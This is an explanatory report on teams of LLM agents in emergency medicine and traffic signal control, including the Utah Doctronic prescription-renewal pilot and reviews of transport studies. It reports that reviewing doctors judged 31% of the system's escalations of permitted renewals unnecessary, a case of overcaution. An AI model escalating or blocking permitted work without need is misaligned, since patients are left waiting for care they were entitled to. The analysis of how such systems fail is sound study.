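# Teams of AI agents in healthcare and urban transport: how they fail and how they can be made safer

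## What are teams of AI agents, and what would they do in a hospital or a traffic network?

An agent team, or multi-agent system, is two or more AI agents that use one another's outputs or contribute to a joint decision. Today the agents usually run on large language models (LLMs), which also power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in medicine and transport are building these teams to take over some of the work that people or simpler software do now, such as diagnosing patients or choosing which stream of traffic gets the green light. Most of the teams exist only in experiments that use stored medical records or traffic simulators.

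### The agent loop

An LLM by itself turns text into text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model plans the next step, the software carries it out with a tool (a database query, a test order, a signal change), the result comes back as new input, and the model plans again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by this plan-act-observe loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government. Published work uses the word more loosely, and some "agents" in medical papers are little more than a single model call with a prompt that assigns a role.

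Reid and colleagues divide an agent into three parts. The model plans. The harness is the software that keeps the loop running, turns the model's text into actions and turns the outcomes back into text. It can also hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop as three short equations. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$ of everything it has done and observed so far. A decision function $\pi$, in practice the LLM, picks an action from that history, the environment $E$ returns an observation, and the harness appends both to the record:

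$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

For an agent that orders medical tests, $a_t$ might be a request for a blood count and $o_t$ the result. The history cannot grow indefinitely, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In the diagnostic team described in *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (2025), an LLM summarises the longest message once the history passes 70% of this limit.

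### Four ways to arrange a team

A single agent keeps the whole case in one history. Splitting the work lets several agents search in parallel, specialise, or check one another, and it makes each part easier to inspect and replace. However, each agent loses direct access to some of what the others have seen. Agents have to condense what they learn into messages, and Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss of information and extra effort a coordination tax. The size of this tax depends on which agents send messages to which others.

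The simplest arrangement is a **pipeline**, in which each agent finishes its part and passes the result on:

> patient's history → agent that orders tests → agent that interprets results → agent that diagnoses

Each arrow between two agents is a handoff, where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The last agent works only from what the previous agent passed to it, unless the designer supplies the full file at every stage.

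An **orchestrator with workers** puts one agent, or an ordinary program, in the middle. It assigns the tasks and collects the results, and the workers have no contact with one another:

> worker 1 ⇄ orchestrator ⇄ worker 2, and orchestrator ⇄ worker 3

Kim and colleagues list several choices the designer of such a team has to make: how the orchestrator combines the workers' answers, whether it may overrule them, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when the work stops.

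In a **discussion**, every agent reads what the others have written and may revise its own answer, for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. A vote or a written synthesis then produces the team's answer:

> surgeon agent ⇄ radiologist agent ⇄ physician agent ⇄ surgeon agent, repeated, then → vote or synthesis

The fourth design has no joint answer at all. **Neighbouring agents that negotiate** each control their own patch and exchange messages only with the agents next to them, adjusting as they go:

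> intersection 1 ⇄ intersection 2 ⇄ intersection 3 ⇄ intersection 4

The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) includes one such system, CoLLMLight, in which the agents at different intersections exchange information about their traffic.

The designs also differ in how much communication and time they need. An orchestrator with ten workers needs ten lines of communication, while a discussion in which all ten talk to each other needs 45, one for each pair. Rounds of debate add time. If three agents debate for three rounds and each may take up to four steps per round, the team can make 36 model calls, while a single agent with the same step limit would make at most four.

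Real systems mix these designs. The system in *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* combines an orchestrator with a discussion. Its manager agent decides which medical specialties a case calls for, creates an agent for each, and then moderates a debate among them.

### An emergency department team

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, split the diagnosis of acute abdominal pain among three agents. One orders tests, one interprets the results and one makes the diagnosis. A simple program routes the work between them. In their example, the patient is a 27-year-old man who has had pain around the navel for 18 hours. The pain has now moved to the lower right of his abdomen, he has no appetite, and his temperature is 38.1 °C.

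Three agents could divide the work on this case. The test-ordering agent reads the history and orders a blood count and a measurement of C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation. The results show 15.2 thousand white cells per microlitre and a CRP of 45 milligrams per litre, and the interpreting agent labels both "high". Based on those labels, the test-ordering agent requests a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis, and the report describes an appendix swollen to 10 millimetres with inflamed fat around it. The diagnosing agent then ranks the possible diagnoses, with acute appendicitis at the top.

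The handoffs matter even in this simple case. If the interpreting agent passes on only the word "high", the diagnosing agent cannot tell a CRP of 45 from one of 300.

Bedi and colleagues run their team on the records of real patients whose care ended long ago, so when the team orders a test, a separate LLM looks up the result in the patient's file. In a working department, ordering a scan would expose the patient to radiation and keep another patient waiting. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) describes a test a little closer to practice, using cases of emergency patients with chest pain. The agent starts from what the staff knew at triage (the first sorting of patients by urgency), orders one test or examination at a time, each at a fixed price, and decides when it has enough evidence to diagnose.

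Other teams include more of the department's roles. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (2026) describes a team whose agents pass work to one another. A triage agent sets safety baselines for the patient's vital signs, a doctor agent forms and revises hypotheses over several rounds, a consultant agent gives a second opinion, and another agent writes computer code for the calculations the doctor agent requests.

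### A road network team

In a traffic network, the natural unit is the intersection. Traffic engineers group the permitted movements through it into phases. *CoordLight* (2026) defines a phase as a set of movements that vehicles can make at the same time without colliding, such as the left turns from north and south. Controlling the signal means choosing the next phase and how long it lasts.

*DGLight* (2026) assigns one LLM agent to each intersection. The agent receives a description of the task, the number of vehicles in each segment of the approaching lanes, and a list of available signal phases. It returns written reasoning and one phase from the list, then repeats the process with updated counts at the next switching time. *ProcessLight* (2026) uses the same arrangement and adds a guide to the reasoning steps.

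An agent that sees only its own approaches can make trouble for the next one. A long green at one intersection delivers a block of cars to its neighbour, and if the neighbour's queue grows long enough it reaches back and blocks the intersection that sent it, which engineers call spillback. Hence the coordinator. *LIDSA* (2026) describes one such system, LLM-AG, in which a central LLM agent forecasts the traffic about to flow into each area and passes the forecast to the local agents. (The local agents in LLM-AG are of an older, non-LLM type.)

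Suppose a main road has four intersections, with an LLM agent at each and a coordinator overseeing them. When a concert ends near the western end, the coordinator predicts a surge of eastbound traffic and notifies all four agents. The agent at the first intersection gives eastbound traffic more green time, and the agents further along start clearing their queues before the cars arrive. If the forecast is wrong, all four intersections give green time to an empty road while the side streets fill up.

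A team can also advise people without controlling anything itself. *Generative artificial intelligence-powered multi-agent paradigm for smart urban mobility* (2025) proposes pairing LLM agents with agents that retrieve data or run simulations, so that traffic operators and planners can ask them questions. The effects of a team's mistakes depend heavily on whether it advises a person or issues commands itself.

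### Why these settings are safety-critical

A missed diagnosis or a badly timed traffic signal can injure or kill someone. A green light shorter than drivers expect, for example, raises the risk of rear-end crashes, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, which a second edition has since replaced.

There is also little time to correct errors. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, list patient triage among the critical workflows that LLM agents can help automate. A patient wrongly ranked as non-urgent may get worse in the waiting room. An intersection agent commits to a new decision every time the signal switches. Reid and colleagues note more generally that agents work at machine speed, so an error can pass through a whole team before a person can step in.

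Many of the actions are also irreversible. A programmer whose coding agent breaks something can usually restore yesterday's version, but nobody can take back a drug that is already in a patient's bloodstream or call back a car that has entered a junction.

### The tools already in place

Hospitals and road authorities have long automated some of these decisions with tools whose behaviour an engineer can write down beforehand. The simplest is the fixed-time traffic signal, which runs through preset greens, yellows and reds in a cycle of constant length. FHWA notes that most of these signals store several timing plans for different times of day.

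An actuated signal responds to traffic according to fixed rules. A detector in the road registers a waiting vehicle. The green then lasts at least a set minimum, typically 7 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less. After that, it ends when no further vehicle has arrived within a set gap, or when it reaches its maximum while someone is waiting on a conflicting approach. Anyone who knows the settings can calculate the longest wait for a green. For example, a junction might have two phases, a maximum green of 40 seconds on the main road and 5 seconds for each change of the lights. A driver who reaches it on the side street just as the green there ends waits through one change, the main road's full green and a second change, which takes at most 50 seconds if the detector works.

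The rules for failure are just as explicit. A separate device, the conflict monitor, watches the signal for malfunctions. When it detects one, the lights should flash red in all directions, according to *Flashing Operation*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation.

More elaborate traffic controllers work in much the same way. Cities around the world use SCOOT and SCATS, which adjust signal timings in real time according to preconfigured logic. Optimisation methods search for the timings that minimise a specified quantity, such as total delay. In hospitals, a rule-based alert fires when, for example, a prescribed dose exceeds a limit or two drugs interact. Nurses using a triage flowchart go through the same questions in the same order every time.

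Predictable rules can still work badly. A fixed-time signal cannot respond to an unexpected surge in traffic, and a dosing alert covers only the situations its designers thought of. LLM agents are attractive because they can take in information that such rules leave out. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lane closure or a crowd of pedestrians, which can change what a familiar set of traffic counts means. But while the designer of an LLM agent specifies its instructions and permitted actions, the model selects among those actions at run time, and a small change in wording can alter the selection. No one can compute the worst case from the agent's settings, as they can for the side-street driver.

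Several designs therefore keep the older tools and add LLMs around them. In *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025), one agent picks the right flowchart, another judges whether the patient has answered the current question, and a third phrases the question under instructions to add nothing, so the medical content stays in the chart. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) has an LLM coordinate several motorway ramps while conventional controllers carry out the precise actions. Sabir and colleagues would make this the default for fast, safety-critical control loops where the LLM's delay or uncertainty cannot be bounded. The intersection agents described above are similarly limited to a list of non-conflicting phases, so a poor choice can create a long queue but cannot by itself give two crossing streams a green light.

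### Older multi-agent systems

Traffic researchers were building "multi-agent" systems well before LLMs, and these are easy to confuse with teams of LLM agents. The older systems use reinforcement learning. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward (for shorter queues, for example), and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. When several such programs learn side by side, the method is called multi-agent reinforcement learning.

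In *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025), each intersection encodes its traffic as a list of numbers and feeds the list to a trained neural network, which returns the next signal operation. The process uses no text. Some older systems do exchange information between intersections, but as numbers in a format fixed during training.

An LLM agent has already been trained on a vast body of text, so its designer can describe the task in words and the agent can start without having practised on that road network. It can also read an incident report. Han and colleagues consider this flexibility its main advantage over reinforcement learning agents, which depend on task-specific training and adapt poorly to unfamiliar situations. They also say LLM agents are easier to interpret, but the same model produces both the written reasoning and the chosen phase, and nothing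 in the design guarantees that the reasoning led to the choice.

Some systems combine the two. LLM-AG uses a central LLM with reinforcement learning at the intersections, and *DGLight* uses a reinforcement learning model to guide further training of its LLM.

### Who governs the team

How much anyone can do about a faulty team depends on who controls its members. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels, according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact:

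- Under **singular governance**, one organisation controls every agent in the system.
- Under **federated governance**, several organisations run their own agents under rules they all accept.
- In an **open environment**, agents interact without any central authority over the whole.

A hospital that runs all three agents of its emergency team is at the singular level, even if it rents the underlying model from a vendor. If its test-ordering agent starts booking scans through an outside imaging company's agent under a contract, the arrangement becomes federated. One city's intersections are also at the singular level, and a scheme shared with the neighbouring city's signals would be federated. Navigation agents from many companies, each steering its own customers around the same jam, would form an open environment.

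An organisation can also change level without deciding to. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to interact with people may end up interacting with their software. If a patient has a personal AI assistant answer the hospital's triage questions, the team gains a member that the hospital neither chose nor controls.

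## How far are agent teams in real use?

The fullest public record of an AI agent team working with real patients comes from Utah, where the company Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions in a pilot since January 2026. Doctronic describes its product as a multi-agent system. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Transport is further behind. Two reviews that covered research up to August 2026 found almost no work that went beyond stored data and simulators.

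### The Utah prescription pilot

State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under state supervision. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for Doctronic. It runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more. While it lasts, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals.

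Doctronic calls its platform "multi-agent" in both the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) and its proposal to the state. The proposal describes a renewal step by step, but it does not say which agent performs which step or what the agents pass to one another. The pilot's results therefore apply to the product as a whole and cannot show whether dividing the work among agents helped.

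A patient who wants to renew a prescription proves their identity through an outside verification service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, the dose and the patient's name from the picture and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

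Otherwise the chatbot takes a medical history. It asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. A separate LLM reviews every conversation for quality. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and send it back to a Doctronic doctor, and the patient can ask for a human at any point.

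The system is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Its list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, ranging from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

Human review loosens in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
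3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the first phase as covering 250 renewals for each class of drug, but the agreement sets the total at 250 patients. The drug list has nine classes, so a count per class would require 2,250 reviews, including at least 250 for blood thinners. Under the agreement, the first 250 patients might include only a handful who take a blood thinner.

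### The first results

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory work. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first for the other 9%.

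A second doctor then looked at those doubtful cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. At these rates, 1,000 requests would divide roughly as follows:

| What the system did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
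| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Escalated to a doctor | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated to a doctor | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither doctor approved matter most for safety, because in a later phase the system would have sent them straight to a pharmacy. They were not necessarily dangerous, since the doctors usually complained that information was missing.

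The agreement rates should be treated with caution. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has since started an independent review. The 97% figure is also generous, because one approval out of two was enough and the second doctor saw only the cases where the first had hesitated. A second doctor might have disagreed with some of the 655 easy approvals. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they too could miss a question it had failed to ask.

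The sample is also small, according to Fierce Healthcare, which gives no figure. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so if the state has kept to the agreed limit, the results cover at most 250 patients, too few to reveal a rare harm. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, says that many patients come back for a second or third prescription.

Doctronic's agreement lists measures to track, including the rate of agreement with doctors, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce was stricter with Legion Health, another company with a prescription-renewal pilot. It requires Legion's system to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. If the two pilots count agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's thresholds.

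Doctors thought that 31% of the escalations were unnecessary, which is the opposite kind of error. In its data sheet, the state welcomes this caution in a new system and says there is no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Any such change would make the 91% figure out of date, because the system would approve some cases that it used to pass to a doctor.

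Doctronic had some favourable evidence before the pilot began. Its proposal cites a study, co-written by Pavelle and Oskowitz, that compared the system with clinicians on 500 urgent-care video consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was compatible in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred Doctronic's in 36.1% of those cases. But the study tested diagnosis of new complaints, while a renewal depends on noticing what has changed in a patient with a long-standing illness.

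### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision in which a doctor has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the medicine still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It warned that patients who keep renewing without such a check may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

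The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It adds that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it does less to address the board's main worry about renewals that no doctor has approved in advance. The letter says the system must show "consistent safety" before moving to phase two, but does not define the term.

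The American College of Physicians (2026) raised similar concerns in a June letter to the board, urging strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a less obvious risk. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in, and may then find other health problems that could be missed if an AI renews the prescription.

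People also disagree about who should supervise the system. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the programme's five overseers were AI specialists and none was a doctor. Utah has since formed a working group with the licensing board, and clinicians in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* review new proposals. The federal position is less clear. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think this includes Doctronic's system. The company's executives would not tell the reporter whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

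The most detailed criticism comes from the state itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines what information the system lacks. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their recent blood pressure or kidney function. If a patient has taken metformin for diabetes for years and their kidneys have recently weakened, a blood test in the family doctor's files would show it, but the pharmacy record would look the same as before. The memo acknowledges that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

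However, the memo also describes the realistic alternative. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of renewal requests and looks at each only briefly. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. Strictly requiring full medical records would also shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, but let them decline.

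The state was more cautious about particular drugs. In the memo, it proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill and requiring regular doctor's visits and up-to-date laboratory results. The laboratory requirement is hard to reconcile with the memo's statement that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state proposed these changes four months after launch, by which time members of the medical and pharmacy boards had already raised concerns publicly.

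### What it means that nobody has reported harm

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its system and the doctors disagreed as no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside security test found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about round-the-clock availability and help in several languages.

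The lack of reported incidents is mildly reassuring, because some patients or pharmacists would probably notice and complain if the system often sent the wrong drug to the pharmacy. But a doctor approved every renewal, so the record is weak evidence of what the software would do alone.

Under the agreement, Doctronic must tell the state about complaints and about any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement does not require the company to look for harm, and it places no duty on hospitals or other doctors. If a patient renews a blood thinner through the chatbot and arrives at an emergency department three weeks later with internal bleeding, the state will not hear of it unless someone links the bleeding to the renewal and then contacts Doctronic or the state.

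Slow harms are even harder to spot. A patient whose blood pressure drug has stopped working may have a stroke a year later, and it will look like any other stroke. To find such cases, someone would have to follow up every patient and compare them with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. If an operator has no duty to report incidents, a system with no known incidents may be safe, or it may have failures that nobody has counted.

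### Other healthcare pilots

Utah has approved other pilots while Doctronic's is still running. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the experiment.

Legion's system must hand a patient to a human clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a staged review much like Doctronic's, in which a doctor checks the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then a random sample each month. Legion's stages are based on the number of requests rather than the number of patients, as Doctronic's are. If each drug is a separate request, someone who renews three drugs uses up three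 of Legion's 250 advance reviews but only one place among Doctronic's first 250 patients.

By far the largest use of Doctronic's technology is its general health chatbot, which gives people information and offers a paid video visit with a doctor but does not prescribe. The company says the chatbot, which has been running since 2023, serves tens of thousands of people a day.

### Transport: capable in simulation, barely tested on roads

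Sabir and colleagues reviewed work released between January 2023 and 3 August 2026 on transport systems built around large AI models. They grouped papers about the same system, which left 42 "study families". Teams of agents are one of five designs in the review, so its totals also include single agents and simpler uses of a model.

The review rates each family on two separate scales. The first describes what the system does:

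| Capability | Definition | Example at a traffic signal |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Interprets or predicts, with no part in a decision | Describes a camera image |
| C1 | Supports a decision that someone else carries out | Recommends a longer green to an operator |
| C2 | Carries out a limited action, real or simulated | Sets the longer green |
| C3 | Observes the result and changes a later decision | Sees a queue forming on the side street and shortens the next green |

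The second describes where researchers tested it:

| Validation | Setting |
|---|---|
| E0 | No test of the task, only a design or demonstration |
| E1 | Stored or fixed data |
| E2 | Closed-loop simulation, in which the system's actions change the simulated traffic |
| E3 | A real transport setting under restrictions or supervision |
| E4 | Sustained routine use, with monitoring, a record of outcomes and a way to handle incidents |

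Fourteen families reach C3, the top level of capability. Thirteen of them have not gone beyond simulation, one has reached controlled real-world tests, and none is in sustained routine use. A test on recorded data from real roads still counts as E1, because the system's choices cannot change what the cars did. A short pilot counts as E3 however well it goes, so the Utah prescription pilot would also be at E3.

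None of the 42 families provides substantial evidence on robustness and failure, such as how a system behaves when a detector breaks. The review also looked for tests of how systems handle missing or contradictory information, such as a camera that shows an empty lane while the road sensor reports a queue. No family had traced the conflicting sources, applied a method for resolving the conflict and shown that the method improved the outcome.

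The review's findings best support using large models for the modest tasks of interpreting a situation, organising evidence and coordinating specialist software. It recommends leaving numerical forecasting, hard safety limits and final authority to conventional systems or people.

One trained reviewer checked each family, so some labels could be wrong. A repeat check with the original labels hidden gave the same capability level for 40 of the 42 families and the same validation level for 37.

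A second review, *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. It covers 127 reports, found in a search of work up to 31 August 2026, on language models of all kinds, not only agents. Three describe a concept, 26 demonstrate a system without measuring it against a reference, and 97 test one on stored data or in simulation. Only one describes a live pilot, and none documents sustained routine operation.

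The live pilot used Traffic-R1, a language model for controlling traffic signals. It ran under supervision, and the only account comes from the model's developers. Many of the other systems leave the action to people. TP-GPT, for example, lets traffic managers question a database in ordinary language. Li and colleagues note that even there, a query can run without an error and still return an imperfect answer.

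The two reviews draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement provides less confirmation than agreement between two independent reviews would. Both also rely on published accounts with enough detail to assess, so neither would have counted any agents that a city or vendor uses without publishing such an account.

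## Is a team of agents more reliable than a single model?

The Utah pilot had no single model for comparison, so the evidence comes from experiments that test a team and a single model on the same cases. Most of these experiments use exam questions, written case descriptions or stored patient records. Teams do better in many of the comparisons, and in a few by a wide margin. But several clinical studies also gave the team more computing or better instructions than the single model. In research on AI teams generally, much of the advantage disappears when the team and the single model get the same amount of computing.

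### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three agents each judge 80% of cases correctly, their mistakes are independent, and the majority decides. All three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in another 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such agents, the majority would be right in 94.2%, and a large enough team would almost never be wrong.

Agents that run on the same model, or read the same misleading note, do not make independent mistakes. Suppose that in 60% of cases all three share one outcome, so they are either all right or all wrong. In those cases a vote is worth no more than one agent's answer, and the team's overall accuracy is

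$$0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.896 \approx 0.838$$

The two extra agents now add less than 4 percentage points instead of almost 10. Adding more agents helps only a little. Even a team of unlimited size would be wrong in 12% of cases, because it would still fail in a fifth of the cases where all its agents answer as a single model would.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a floor of this kind exists under a smoother assumption, in which a hidden score decides whether each model errs and the scores of any two models have correlation $\rho$. If each model is right with probability $\alpha$, the error of a majority vote among ever more models falls only to

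$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.3 leaves a floor of about 6%.

Shared errors do even more damage when agents are meant to catch each other's misses. A hospital might let any one of three agents raise the alarm about an emergency. If each agent independently misses 20% of emergencies, all three miss an emergency only 0.8% of the time. If the three succeed or fail together in 60% of cases and act independently in the rest, they all miss it 12.3% of the time, about 15 times as often.

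The best voting rule therefore depends on how much the agents' errors overlap. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model of this overlap to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The fitted model predicted how committees would do on new items, and it could be used to choose how many votes should trigger an action when missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm.

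### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong option in 42% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

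Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so buying from several vendors may not provide independent opinions. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both correctly answered a question it marked wrongly would count as sharing an error.

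A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not always select it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

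Copies of one model offer even less variety. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically cut the error by only 1–2%, whereas averaging independent, unbiased guesses would have cut it by more than half. The copies' answers differed but were scattered around a shared wrong value, so averaging removed the scatter and left the shared error.

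Mixing models helped a little. A standard formula, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies to groups of related models, converts $n$ votes with correlation $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Different models' answers to the Fermi problems had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above 1.7.

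### Splitting up separate tasks

The largest advantage for a clinical team comes from a study in which the agents had nothing to discuss because their tasks were unrelated. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models batches of 5 to 80 tasks. The tasks included finding a research abstract, a detail from a discharge note or a drug dose. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool.

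With 5 tasks, the team of workers was right 90.6% of the time and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, the team's accuracy fell to 65.3% and the single agent's to 16.6%. These figures are averages across four models of very different strength. The best model, GPT-4.1-mini, stayed above 91% as a team of workers but dropped from 96% to 34% as a single agent.

The likely reason is that a model handles a short, relevant prompt better than a long one filled with other patients' requests. An agent calculating a child's dose in a conversation with 79 other requests can easily use the wrong weight. But the study did not test a single agent that does the tasks one at a time with a clean history for each, which would keep the prompts just as short. The result is therefore good evidence against overloading one conversation, but little evidence on whether agents benefit from working together.

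Diagnosing one patient is different because each step depends on the one before. Bedi and colleagues used 2,400 records of patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder or colon. They ran eight models alone on half of the cases and picked the best one for each of three roles (test ordering, interpretation and diagnosis). They then tested the three chosen models as a team on the other half.

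The hand-picked team made the right diagnosis in 67.7% of cases, while another team reached 77.4%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made the diagnoses in the hand-picked team, had scored 78% working alone on the first half. Placing it after the two best specialists seems to have lowered its accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Across all 26 teams and 8 single agents, the teams were better at the intermediate steps. They won 78% of head-to-head comparisons on choosing tests efficiently and 88% on labelling laboratory values as high, normal or low, but only 53% on the diagnosis itself. Efficient test ordering was almost uncorrelated with a correct diagnosis, so a hospital that checked only the individual steps could pick the wrong team. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and newer ones may pass information along better.

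### Second opinions on the same case

Other teams have every member answer the same question and then combine the answers. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, built three "councils" of four models each and gave them 100 written eye cases. Each member answered separately, then ranked all four answers without knowing which model had written each one. A chair model then wrote the final answer. Another language model graded the results against expert solutions.

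The councils did clearly better than their average member. The comparison with the best member is less flattering:

| Council | Harmful answers, average member | Harmful answers, best member | Harmful answers, council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 22.5% | 7% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 10% |
| Fast commercial models | 31.8% | 9% (GPT-5.2) | 16% |
| Open models | 38.5% | 28% (Kimi K2) | 22% |

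Each council's diagnostic accuracy was within one point of its best member's. Only the open models' council produced fewer harmful answers than each of its members, and that result reversed with a second grading model, where the rate of harmful answers was 32% for GLM 4.7 and 36% for the council.

A council is still somewhat useful to a hospital that does not know which model is best, because it performs almost as well as its best member. A hospital that can test the models on its own cases may do better by using only the best one. Of the councils' harmful answers, 60% were harmful only because they left out something necessary, compared with 45% of the individual models' harmful answers. Agents that keep only what they all agree on may drop a correct warning that only one of them raised.

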